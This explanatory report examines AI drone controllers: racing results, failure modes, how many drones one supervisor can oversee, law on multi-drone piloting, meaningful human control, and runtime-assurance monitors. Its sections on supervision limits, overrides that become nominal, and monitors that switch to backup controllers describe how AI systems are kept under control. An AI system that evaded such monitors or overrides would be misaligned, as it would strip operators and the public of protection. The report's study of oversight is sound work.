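MonoRace beat three human world champions to win the knockout tournament. It won its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and neither opponent recorded a time. Neither drone recorded a time in the final, so that win is weak evidence about speed. The other AI teams did much worse, and two lost their quarter-finals to people who took 23 and 24 seconds because the AI drones recorded no time. In 2025 the best AI controller was faster than the champions, but a typical one might not finish.

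In the next year's contest, held in January 2026, the human pilot Minchan Kim of South Korea beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), an article on the institute's own website, describes how Kim often let the AI drone lead early and flew cleanly behind it until it crashed. In the deciding race, the AI drone hit a gate and could not recover. The institute's team had set the fastest AI lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, according to *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (ITWeb, 2026), which carries the organiser's press release. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said the difference was that Kim could recover from a crash and the AI drone could not.

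Other drones in the air make the task much harder. At the same event, four AI drones raced one another. Two hit gates almost immediately, another spun off course and only one finished. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of this problem to training, because a policy that has only flown alone does not account for other drones. In simulated races between four copies of such a policy, all the drones followed the same line, and the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%.

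Geles and colleagues instead trained a policy against a changing set of opponents, including earlier versions of itself and policies that ignored other drones. This halved collisions and made the policy only 0.03 seconds a lap slower in simulation. They raced it against Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion. In five one-on-one races, the AI drone always finished, while Schaepper covered on average 53% of the distance before crashing out. When he flew against three AI drones at once, they completed about 92% of the distance and he completed 58%.

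The researchers say Schaepper took more risks because he was behind. That fits his time trials, in which he never crashed, but it is based on nine races by one man. The AI drones in this experiment also had an advantage over Swift and MonoRace, because a motion-capture system gave them their own positions and they received the relative position and speed of every rival. The experiment is good evidence that software can learn to fly around other drones, but it doesn't show that a drone could do this with only its own camera.

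### What racing leaves out

Racing mostly tests stability and navigation, which software had already largely taken over from remote pilots. It tests them at extreme speed but involves little of the rest of a pilot's job. Nobody in a race has to decide whether the weather is good enough to take off or where to land a failing drone in a town.

The surroundings are also unusually easy to recognise. Live Science reported that MonoRace had no preloaded map of the course, but Bahnam and colleagues' own account describes one, and their software relies on the gates being rectangular. The American defence company Anduril founded AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest between AI teams in which the drones had no such map. Lupa.cz's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* reports that no team at the semi-final in California knew in advance exactly where the gates would be. A Kazakh team's drone took off at full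 speed and crashed into the first gate. A Czech team's drone found one gate, flew carefully through it and only then looked for the next, which one of the team's founders compared to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat. The Czech team came ninth of fifteen.

Even that contest was indoors, and the rules of the AI Grand Prix provide for consistent lighting for the sake of fairness. A delivery drone has to fly in low sun, rain and gusts between buildings.

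The biggest difference between racing and flying over houses is the consequence of a crash. MonoRace describes several trained policies, some faster and some safer. The most reliable one succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4%), and most of the five failures had to do with hardware or development work. A racing team can repair the drone and try again, but a company flying over houses could not accept a failure rate close to that, whatever the cause.

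### General-purpose models and human drone operators

A general-purpose model might handle situations that do not arise in racing, because it can interpret scenes it was not trained for. According to GovAI's paper, such models do not yet match human drone operators. Small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle many of the complex decisions on a battlefield. Large models can make such decisions but have not been shown to do so reliably when conditions change.

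Tests of earlier models support the same conclusion. *UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025) tested 32 language models on multiple-choice questions about drone flights. The models did well on perception and rules but had persistent trouble managing energy, coordinating several drones and weighing ethical considerations. Choosing an answer from a list is also much easier than flying. The paper also describes a study by Xiao and colleagues in which models searched simulated landscapes for objects. Those models explored sensibly but had difficulty stopping in the right place, and collision rates were high. Newer models have surpassed the ones in these tests, so GovAI's later assessment is stronger evidence.

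A more capable model is also harder to fit on a drone, because it needs more memory and a heavier chip that drains the battery faster. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best are "at least one to three years" from fitting on board most drones, provided that current hardware limits and efficiency trends hold. Counting from November 2026, that means late 2027 to late 2029 at the earliest. The estimate covers only what a drone could carry, and GovAI gives no date for when such a model would respond fast enough and do the job well.

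A drone could use a larger model over a data link, but an enemy could jam the link, and avoiding jamming is the main reason for moving the decisions on board. GovAI expects armed forces to combine these approaches and to use less reliable systems where mistakes matter less, such as on unarmed flights or away from civilians. It advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, published in August 2026, likewise describes drone autonomy as improving but still needing significant pilot involvement.

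### Holding a target after the link fails

Armed forces already buy software for a much narrower job, finishing an attack that a person has begun. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it in the camera picture. The software then finds the same object in each new picture and steers towards it, so the attack can continue if jamming or a hill cuts the link. Engineers call this terminal (last-stage) guidance.

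Neros, a Californian drone maker, says its Archer AI drone can fly itself to "an operator-selected target". Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros after the company came first in one category of a competition and third in another. Those rankings reflect how the whole drone and its crew performed, so they don't establish how well the guidance works.

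A person still chooses the target, whereas some drones pick their own. But once the link is lost, that person can't cancel the attack if a civilian walks into view. If the software switches from the selected truck to a similar one parked beside it, nobody can correct the mistake.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that drones in Ukraine had reached only partial autonomy and that human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. Claims about how much last-stage guidance improves the hit rate there are hard to check because the flight records belong to military units, which have reason to keep them secret, and manufacturers, which have an interest in reporting a high rate.

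The hit rate also depends on what the source counts. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 fail or crash on the way, and 30 of the remaining 60 hit their targets. The hit rate is 30% of launches or 50% of attacks, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the second figure. To tell whether the software improved the hit rate, an outsider would also need the rate for manually flown drones against similar targets under similar jamming. Otherwise, a high rate might only mean that the unit chose easier targets.

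### How AI controllers fail

The most common worry is that an AI controller may fail in an unfamiliar scene. Swift's developers warned that it could fail if the track looked different from how it did in training, for instance under other lighting, whereas human pilots adapt easily. Al Shehhi described the same weakness in her team's drone more than three years after the Swift races. More varied training helps, although a team can only vary the things it has thought of. MonoRace's developers pasted artificial gates onto pictures of warehouses, car parks and empty halls, then altered the colours and added noise.

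Recognition can also fail in a familiar scene. A network that classifies objects in camera images may put an object in the wrong category, or miss it because no category fits. At the 2025 event in Abu Dhabi, MonoRace flew into another team's drone during a four-drone race because its software could not detect other drones. Outdoors, the objects are more varied and the distances greater. Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that Anduril's autonomous aircraft failed to detect either of their first two test fires at a wildfire competition in Alaska in the summer of 2026. Such a miss could come from the recognition software, a weak sensor or a badly chosen search route.

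False position signals are more dangerous than missing ones because they are harder to detect. Many drones find their position from navigation satellites. Jamming the satellite signals leaves the receiver with no position, which software can easily notice. In spoofing, an attacker transmits imitation signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. That position looks valid, so the drone may be off its route while its software calculates that it is on it.

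A drone's own sensors can have a similar effect without any attacker. MonoRace's accelerometer could measure up to 16 times the force of gravity, but hard turns combined with vibration exceeded that limit. Its readings became badly wrong, the position estimate drifted and the drone crashed. The developers added a check that compared each reading with a mathematical model's prediction and used the prediction when the two differed too much. One policy completed two of four flights without the check and three of three with it. Seven flights are too few to prove much, but when the team reran the data from a crash with the check, the corrected estimate showed the drone heading for the gate it hit.

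These faults are most dangerous when the controller acts on a wrong estimate as if it were certain. MonoRace's steering network receives a single estimated state and treats it as exact. The Kalman filter does estimate its own uncertainty, but that estimate was also wrong during the accelerometer failures, so the developers had to raise it artificially to give the camera more influence. The filter also discards sightings that differ too much from its prediction, which protected the drone when electrical interference corrupted half of its pictures. But if the prediction is wrong, the filter can discard correct sightings.

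A related problem is that a recognition network's score of 99% for an object doesn't mean it is right 99 times in 100, especially in scenes unlike its training pictures. People can be confidently wrong too. The Nogales pilot mistook a working console for a frozen one, but he had an instructor who could walk in and spot the misplaced lever. When an AI controller flies alone, its judgments are checked only if its designers have built in a separate check, and every drone with the same software is liable to make the same mistake.

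## One person supervising many AI-flown aircraft

An organisation that adopts AI controllers usually starts by turning its remote pilots into supervisors, who step in when the software flying the drone needs help. Since a single drone may rarely need help, the organisation can then assign more drones to each supervisor. If one pilot supervises ten drones instead of one, the wage cost per drone falls by 90%.

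The number of drones one person can safely supervise depends on how often a drone needs help, how long the help takes and how often several need it at once.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a person can leave a drone alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used these durations to work out how much of a person's time one robot takes up:

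share of time = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Dividing 1 by that share gives the fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A drone that flies well for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help takes up a tenth of a person's time. The person can help nine other drones while the first one flies itself, so the fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) is 9/1 + 1 = 10.

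This result assumes perfect timing. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that the formula has vehicles asking for help one at a time and getting it instantly, from a person who is never idle when one needs attention and always attends to the right one. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the time that a drone spends waiting:

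fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. The person also needs time to re-orient after switching between drones. If these delays add 0.8 minutes to each intervention, the fan-out in the example falls to 9/1.8 + 1 = 6.

Both figures are upper limits. At a fan-out of 10, each drone takes up a tenth of the person's time, so the person is busy for the entire shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. On the simple formula, staying within 70% would mean supervising at most seven drones.

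Neglect time depends on more than software quality. Olsen and Goodrich noted that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach an obstacle. People who don't trust a robot step in sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time. And a robot can seem to be doing well while it heads into a dead end. A drone could likewise hold its course perfectly while flying towards an area that the police have just closed.

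*FleetScape* (2026) describes a system for supervising fleets of inspection drones and shows how engineers estimate fan-out in practice. In pilot tests, people took about 5 seconds to deal with a take-off after charging, 38 seconds to fly a drone by hand after a collision warning or loss of satellite positioning, and 51 seconds to replan a route. Each drone needed an intervention about every 263 seconds, and half of these interventions were take-offs. These figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12. But the 38 seconds include only 5 for the person to understand the situation, which may be far too few when the problem is unfamiliar.

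### Ten aircraft in a storm

Suppose one person is supervising ten drones when a storm reaches all of them at once, and each needs one minute of individual help. The last drone waits nine minutes, and at 20 metres a second it flies almost 11 km in that time. If the person also needs 0.8 minutes to re-orient before helping each drone after the first, the last drone waits about 16 minutes. With a limit of six drones, the last would still wait five minutes, even without time to re-orient.

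Better software can reduce the supervisor's average workload without shortening this wait. If the neglect time rises from 9 minutes to 99, ten drones keep the supervisor busy only 10% of the time, but the last drone in the storm still waits nine minutes. The formula now allows 100 drones, and if the company flies that many, a storm that hits them all leaves the last one waiting 99 minutes.

A supervisor's average workload can be low even when the worst case is unmanageable. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot arms, estimated that ten arms would take up between 8.5% and 31% of one supervisor's time, depending on the task. It also warned that these averages don't show how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be.

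A US military-funded study found the same problem at a larger scale. According to IEEE Spectrum, one person could manage more than 100 ground and air robots and was overloaded only 3% of the time in a particularly challenging experiment. Julie Adams, one of the researchers, told DroneDJ that the supervisors' workload often crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time. Over an eight-hour shift, 3% would be about 14 minutes. Those minutes may be harmless if nothing is urgent, but people are most likely to be overloaded when a lot is going wrong.

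Drones in one fleet often fly through the same weather, depend on the same communications network and run the same software, so a problem that affects one may affect them all. Formulas that treat requests for help as independent will underestimate how often several drones need help at once.

A supervisor can reduce the harm by helping the most urgent drone first. The last drone still waits nine minutes, but it can be one safely circling over a field. This only works if the display ranks the problems by urgency. At Nogales, the console used the same tone for every fault.

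Another solution is to send one order to the whole fleet. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that a single command to many robots reduces the interaction time for each. If "land at the nearest safe site" suits all ten drones, the supervisor can respond to the storm with one intervention instead of ten. But each drone must then find its own site. If some are low on battery and others are over a motorway, the AI controllers make the difficult decisions and the supervisor only tells them when to start.

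### Experiments with four drones and with a hundred

Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Nine were military officers or trainees, and none had flown drones operationally. Three people used each of four versions of the software:

| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a timeline |
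| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes |
| Superactive | Used the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed within 30 seconds |

Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the person hadn't noticed a problem, but only 35 seconds for the person to finish with another drone. When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays from the busier session into the formula, the predicted fan-out fell by 36% for the superactive version and by up to 67% for the others.

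With three people per version, the experiment can't reliably rank the designs. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time, so the delays in seconds don't carry over to real flights. The experiment is still useful evidence that unnoticed problems can matter more than queues. Automating the weapons reduced the work, but people still lost track of what their drones were doing.

Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) were much more optimistic in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. They worked with Wing, a delivery company, whose simulator showed pilots a fleet flying around Dallas–Fort Worth. Each pilot supervised 25 to 30 airborne drones for one hour and 80 to 100 for another. During each hour, the pilots had to watch for a crewed aircraft crossing the area, then for two at once, and finally for bad weather that required pausing the whole operation.

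The researchers estimated workload from body sensors, eye tracking and sound. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the conditions. The pilots also did well on questions that tested their understanding of the situation.

This is probably because most of the pilots' work did not depend on the number of drones. They looked most at the display of crewed aircraft, and Wing's drones can respond to many unexpected events without a person. When a helicopter or storm affects a hundred drones in one area, a pilot can deal with it by pausing them all. The fan-out formula describes this job poorly because it adds up the help that each drone needs.

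The results from Adams and colleagues don't justify their claim to "debunk" the theory that supervising more drones harms a pilot's performance. Only six pilots did the busiest session, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. All six did it second, after practising with fewer drones. They also knew roughly when the new weather report would come, and none of the planned events involved several drones developing different faults. The researchers planned a second phase to test factors they expected to cause more difficulty, including the size and geography of the area.

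Other experiments give very different numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding simulated robots levelled off at about eight in a search task designed by Olsen and Wood, but it found no such limit for some other tasks. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* reports that pilots in wildfire simulations could successfully supervise four aircraft even in complex situations. The figures of four, eight and a hundred come from different tasks, so they don't measure a single human limit. A drone working near a fire may need new instructions whenever the wind changes, while a delivery drone follows a planned route to a known address.

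### Automation bias and long monitoring

A supervisor also has to recognise when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed more events when it failed to warn them, and some followed its wrong recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them. The students without the aid did better on the monitoring part of the task.

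Cummings and Mitchell found that when people using the active version had no urgent task, they fixated on the busy periods the software had predicted. They spent so long improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and queues built up. The software's recommendations did harm by drawing attention away from more important things. They weren't exactly wrong, although solving one conflict sometimes created another.

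Supervising a large fleet makes automation bias harder to avoid. A pilot with one drone can compare the software's advice with the camera picture, but a pilot with 80 has to accept most of the advice unchecked. Telling that pilot to be more sceptical would not help much without also saying which advice to check.

Long periods without work cause a different problem, distraction. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and other colleagues had people supervise simulated vehicles for four hours, using software that needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The participants were distracted for almost half the time, and four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of it. The second-best performer did well by regularly switching attention back to the task.

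A good supervisor may therefore not need to watch the screen for a whole shift. But the participants were helping software with tasks they had trained for. Taking over a damaged drone after three quiet hours is harder, because the supervisor has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this kind of take-over is so difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

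1. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to automate. People are left with the others, including emergencies that the designers did not foresee.
2. People keep their skills by using them. Someone who only monitors gets little practice and becomes worse at controlling the system by hand.
3. A person who has been in control knows what has happened over the past few minutes. A person who has been monitoring may have to reconstruct it during the emergency.
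4. People cannot watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens, so they may discover the problem late.

One drawback of more reliable software is that the supervisor gets even less practice before the rare emergency. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training operators.

Better alerts can spare supervisors constant watching and, if they show what the drone has been doing for the past few minutes, help them understand the situation faster. But designers can only write alerts for faults they have thought of, and someone still has to notice when the alert system fails. Even a helpful alert can absorb too much attention, as happened with the active version of Cummings and Mitchell's software.

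Training is a better answer to the loss of skill. Bainbridge recommended regular manual control, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Instructors can't rehearse faults nobody has imagined, but they can teach general ways to diagnose them. Kurt Carraway's Global Hawk unit did something like this by spending more time on the aircraft's logic than on landings. But training doesn't help the tenth drone in the storm, because even a well-trained supervisor has to deal with the others first.

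Designers can also remove the need for manual skill. The supervisor of a delivery fleet might have only a few simple orders, such as "wait", "return" and "land", which the drones carry out themselves. Bainbridge's argument about lost flying skills then matters much less, and the Wing results suggest that one person can supervise many drones this way. Her point about unforeseen emergencies still applies, but the AI controller now has to handle them.

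### Staffing ratios and legal limits

ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that works for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported that section 107.35 of the federal regulations stopped one person from operating several small drones at once and so limited commercial and public-safety services. A police department flying under this rule needs a pilot for each drone in the air unless the FAA grants it a waiver.

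Delivery companies can have much higher ratios of drones to pilots, but a quoted ratio can overstate how many drones a pilot is supervising in the air. In the Wing experiment, a simulator setting called the "PIC ratio" (PIC means pilot in command) controlled how many drones one pilot could be responsible for. A setting of 200 put 80 to 100 drones in the air, and a setting of 45 put up 25 to 30. The fleet in the busiest session had 446 drones. A company could thus describe the same pilot as responsible for 446, 200 or 90 drones, but only the last figure is the number that might need help at once. Even 90 was not Wing's staffing ratio at the time, because its pilots normally handled fewer drones and launch sites.

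The FAA's proposed Part 108 would create general rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under the version published in August 2025, an organisation with a permit, the simpler form of approval, could have up to 100 active drones for package delivery and up to 25 for farming, aerial surveying or certain public-interest work. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that a draft of the final rule went to the White House for review in July 2026, so these limits may change.

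A limit on fleet size doesn't determine how many drones each person supervises. Under the proposal, "flight coordinators" would monitor individual flights, but a company with 100 drones could meet the fleet limit with ten coordinators or one. In the storm, the number of drones per coordinator matters more than the size of the fleet. The fleet limit still reduces the number of drones that one bad software update could affect.

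In the UK, no specific law stops a remote pilot from flying several drones at once outside the low-risk "open" category. The Law Commission found that the lack of a specific rule leaves people unsure whether one person can legally be the pilot of them all. If the government allows such operations, the Commission wants the rules to state explicitly that one person can be the pilot of several drones. It hopes this would encourage trials, which could supply the missing safety evidence.

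The Commission rejected a fixed upper limit on the number of drones per pilot. More respondents to its consultation wanted a limit than did not, but most of those in favour did not want the law to set a number. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* quotes the final report's reasoning that a fixed limit "would risk being arbitrary and could inhibit flexibility and innovation". The CAA would instead continue to assess each application and write any limit into the permission. The Commission would like the CAA to publish guidance on limits and additional safeguards once it has enough experience.

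The experiments support that decision. A limit of four drones per supervisor might suit firefighting but be needlessly strict for deliveries, while a limit of 100 would be reckless for drones that need individual help. But case-by-case approval depends on good evidence, and low average workloads don't show that a company's supervisors can handle a storm. The CAA could ask each company for the longest time any drone would wait if the whole fleet needed help, and what the drone would do while waiting.

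### Handing a flight back to a person

A drone might fly autonomously over the sea and return to supervised flight before it reaches a town. The Law Commission did not recommend a general rule for such switches, partly because they raise questions about human performance that it considered outside its expertise.

A warning distance that works well in a test with one drone can be much too short in a fleet. Suppose a drone is flying towards a town at 25 metres a second, and its supervisor needs one minute to understand its situation and take over. The drone has to alert the supervisor at least 1.5 km before the town. If nine other drones are already waiting and each takes a minute, it has to send the alert at least 15 km before.

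Responsibility is harder to assign during the switch. UK law defines a remote pilot by the ability to intervene, so a supervisor assigned to the drone might become its pilot as soon as the override starts working, before looking at the screen. A fairer rule would transfer responsibility only when the supervisor accepts the flight, after seeing the drone's position, battery level, faults and recent actions. Until then, the operating organisation would remain responsible. If nobody accepted by a set point, the drone would follow a pre-approved procedure, such as circling over the water or landing before the town.

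When a drone switches from supervised to autonomous flight, no person has to be re-oriented, but the drone can still carry a fault into the next phase. At Nogales, the engine failed during a transfer of control because of the position of a lever on the second console. An AI controller would need to check the drone's state before taking over and refuse the transfer if anything was outside its limits. The records would also have to show which settings the pilot had left, or investigators might be unable to tell whose mistake caused a later crash.

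### When the power to intervene is only nominal

A supervisor can have a working override and still be unable to prevent an accident. To be useful, the override has to take effect in time:

time to notice + time in the queue + time to understand and decide + data-link delay < time until the accident

Suppose a drone is 40 seconds from hitting a power line. Its supervisor takes 10 seconds to notice and 25 to understand the problem and choose an order, which takes another 1.2 seconds to reach the drone. The order arrives after about 36 seconds, just in time. If the supervisor first has to spend a minute on another drone, it arrives after about 96 seconds, which is too late. An override that gives a supervisor real control over one drone therefore becomes nominal when the supervisor is responsible for ten.

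In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the person had 30 seconds to veto a drone's decision to fire, which would leave 7.5 seconds for each decision if all four drones prepared to fire at the same time. The software went ahead unless someone objected, so a person who was too slow had the same effect as one who agreed. If the software needed approval instead, a slow answer would leave the weapon unfired. Requiring approval would not work for avoiding a collision, where doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice.

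A supervisor who has enough time to intervene may still fail to do so. If they see only the AI controller's interpretation of the scene, and that interpretation is wrong, they may see no sign of a problem. They may also hesitate to use an override that stops a hundred deliveries, particularly after earlier false alarms and complaints from managers. UK law would still treat the supervisor as the remote pilot of every drone, and they could take the blame for an accident they had no realistic chance of preventing.

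An operating organisation could test whether a supervisor is really in control by adding simulated faults to ordinary shifts without warning, sometimes on several drones at once, and counting how many the supervisor corrects in time. Intervention records alone aren't enough, because a supervisor who intervenes twice a year may have excellent software or may be missing most of its mistakes. If supervisors often fail the test with ten drones but succeed with three, the organisation can assign fewer drones to each supervisor. If they fail even with one, the drone has to be safe enough to fly without them.

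## Controlling an aircraft that nobody can override

When nobody can intervene in a flight, any human control over it has to come from decisions made before take-off. People can decide where the drone may go, how it responds to other aircraft and when it aborts the flight and lands. This may not amount to control, because they can't intervene if the drone encounters a situation they didn't expect.

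The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons, where it became popular before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition that also covers civil machines. They argue that being present isn't enough for control, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on may know too little to control anything. They also argue that a person can be in control without being nearby or acting at that moment.

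### Tracking and tracing

The definition builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. Someone who has been brainwashed acts on somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and set two conditions for it.

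**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that matter for them. For a drone that should give way to helicopters, this requires both of the following:

- If a helicopter were in the way, the drone would give way.
- If no helicopter were in the way, the drone would carry on.

Both statements concern what would happen in a range of situations, so one successful flight can't prove them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

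**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control a car but is still responsible for a crash because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, someone who approved a drone flight weeks earlier may be responsible for a collision.

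### A rescue helicopter on the route

Suppose an autonomous drone is carrying a parcel along a valley when a rescue helicopter descends to a road accident ahead. The accident happened after the drone took off, so nobody could have planned the route around it. The drone can receive the position signals that many aircraft broadcast, and its software keeps it at least 200 metres from any aircraft it detects.

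The drone turns away from a broadcasting helicopter because it responds to the signal, much as the wolf software responded to snow, although its behaviour looks like tracking. If the helicopter's transmitter has failed, or a ridge blocks the signal, the drone flies on. A camera that recognises helicopters would make the drone respond to the helicopter itself more often.

Avoiding a collision is also not the only reason that matters here, because the rescuers need to be able to work. A drone that circles 200 metres away until its route is clear may delay the helicopter's take-off with a patient on board. To track that reason, the drone would have to recognise a rescue and leave the area. But if it is carrying a defibrillator that the rescuers have asked for, it should stay and deliver it. A remote pilot could find out whether they had asked for it with one phone call.

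Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest changing a driverless car's surroundings when it can't cope with them, for instance by giving driverless cars separate lanes away from cyclists. Drone corridors could similarly keep most helicopters and drones apart, but a rescue helicopter has to land where the accident is, which may be inside a corridor.

Tracing depends on who knows about the receiver's limits. If the company's safety manager knows that the drone can't detect a silent helicopter and that she will have to answer for the flight, the tracing condition is met even though the drone tracks badly. But suppose the supplier's engineers know about the limit and assume that the company will avoid places where helicopters land. The manager accepts responsibility for the flights but thinks the drone detects every aircraft. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so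 tracing fails even though no one meant any harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty to make such limits easy for users to check.

### Objections to the two conditions

An obvious objection is that a person who can't stop a flight doesn't control it, however well they understand the drone. The safety manager might see the silent helicopter on a news broadcast, realise that the drone is two minutes away and be unable to intervene. Meeting the two conditions shows that she controlled the decision to use this drone on this route, but not that she controls the flight itself. Using "control" for both hides the loss of the ability to intervene, which matters little over an empty sea but much more in a valley where the situation can change within minutes.

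It is also difficult to decide whose reasons count. The customer wants the parcel, the company wants to save battery power and the rescuers want the airspace clear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave this open in their definition, though for driverless cars they would start from the traffic rules. Aviation rules could likewise settle most conflicts between drones and helicopters.

But suppose the company deliberately programs its drone to ignore helicopters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that when a commander knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under control because it does what the commander wants. By that reasoning, the company's drone is under meaningful human control too. They accept this and say that control is necessary for good behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Still, it is hard to see how a drone that ignores helicopters responds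 to the "relevant" moral reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also tried to resolve an ambiguity in current thinking about the concept.

The definition also has no threshold for reliability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that people must set a reasonable standard for each purpose, which leaves open whether a drone that gives way to 99 helicopters out of 100 is good enough. Regulators would have to choose the number, and engineers would have to build a drone that meets it.

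### Flight boundaries, landing and termination

The simplest way to limit an autonomous flight is a boundary, often called a geofence. Before take-off, staff load map coordinates and a maximum height into the drone. Software then compares the drone's position with these limits and turns or stops the drone before it crosses one.

A stored boundary can keep a drone away from a hospital's helipad, but to avoid the site of a new accident, the drone needs updated information in flight. The Law Commission expects traffic services for drones to supply data on hazards, weather and other aircraft, mostly without a human controller. A rescue service could use such a system to close the valley, and every drone that received the notice would turn away.

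Read literally, the UK's test for a remote pilot might make the officer who closes the valley the pilot of every drone that turns round. It would make more sense to treat the closure as a rule that the drones follow, like a red light, but the law would need to make this clear. By contrast, if a company's staff can use an emergency stop button to end a particular flight, that flight has a remote pilot and isn't autonomous.

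Without such a button, the drone's own systems have to determine when to abandon the planned flight. Designers can program a series of responses: wait in the air, fly home, land at a site that staff have checked, and finally terminate the flight by stopping the motors. Termination can be better than letting a faulty drone fly on towards a town.

Where a terminated drone lands depends on its height and speed. A drone flying 60 metres up at 20 metres a second falls for about 3.5 seconds and lands about 70 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. If a parachute slows the fall to 5 metres a second, the descent takes 12 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres a second carries the drone about 96 metres. The parachute softens the impact but makes it harder to predict who will be underneath. Designers have to weigh these effects before the flight, using what they know about the ground below.

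The termination system also needs its own power supply and sensors. Otherwise the fault that makes termination necessary could also prevent it.

### How runtime assurance works

Boundaries and emergency landings help only if something activates them in time. The AI controller could activate them, but its own mistake may be the reason they are needed. In runtime assurance, engineers therefore add a much simpler monitor that checks the AI controller's commands and switches to a backup controller if they would lead to danger. Engineers write the monitor and backup as ordinary rules, which are short enough to verify thoroughly.

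The guarantee depends on the drone being in a recoverable state at each check, meaning a state from which the backup could take over and keep the drone within its limits. The flight starts in a recoverable state. At each check, the monitor accepts the AI controller's command only if the drone will still be in a recoverable state at the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over, and because the current state is recoverable, it can keep the drone within its limits. The drone therefore never leaves those limits, however bad the AI controller's commands are.

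Suppose the AI controller is flying towards the boundary around a hospital at 20 metres a second. The backup can slow the drone by 4 metres a second every second, so its stopping distance is:

speed² / (2 × braking) = 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m

The monitor adds 2 metres for the tenth of a second that the switch takes and 10 metres for possible error in the drone's position, so the backup needs 62 metres in total. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the drone moves 2 metres between checks.

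1. At 65 metres from the boundary, the AI controller commands the drone to continue. At the next check the drone will be 63 metres away, which is still enough, so the monitor accepts the command.
2. At 63 metres, the same command would bring the drone to 61 metres. The monitor rejects it and switches to the backup.
3. The drone covers 2 metres during the switch and 50 while braking. After about five seconds it has stopped, 11 metres from the boundary by its own estimate. Even if that estimate is wrong by the full 10 metres, the drone is still outside.
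4. The backup flies the drone to a stored landing site. It can't simply hover, because the battery would eventually run out.

The monitor doesn't need to diagnose why the AI controller was flying towards the hospital. It also interferes no earlier than necessary. At 10 metres a second, the drone could stop in 12.5 metres, so the monitor would let the AI controller fly much closer to the hospital before interfering.

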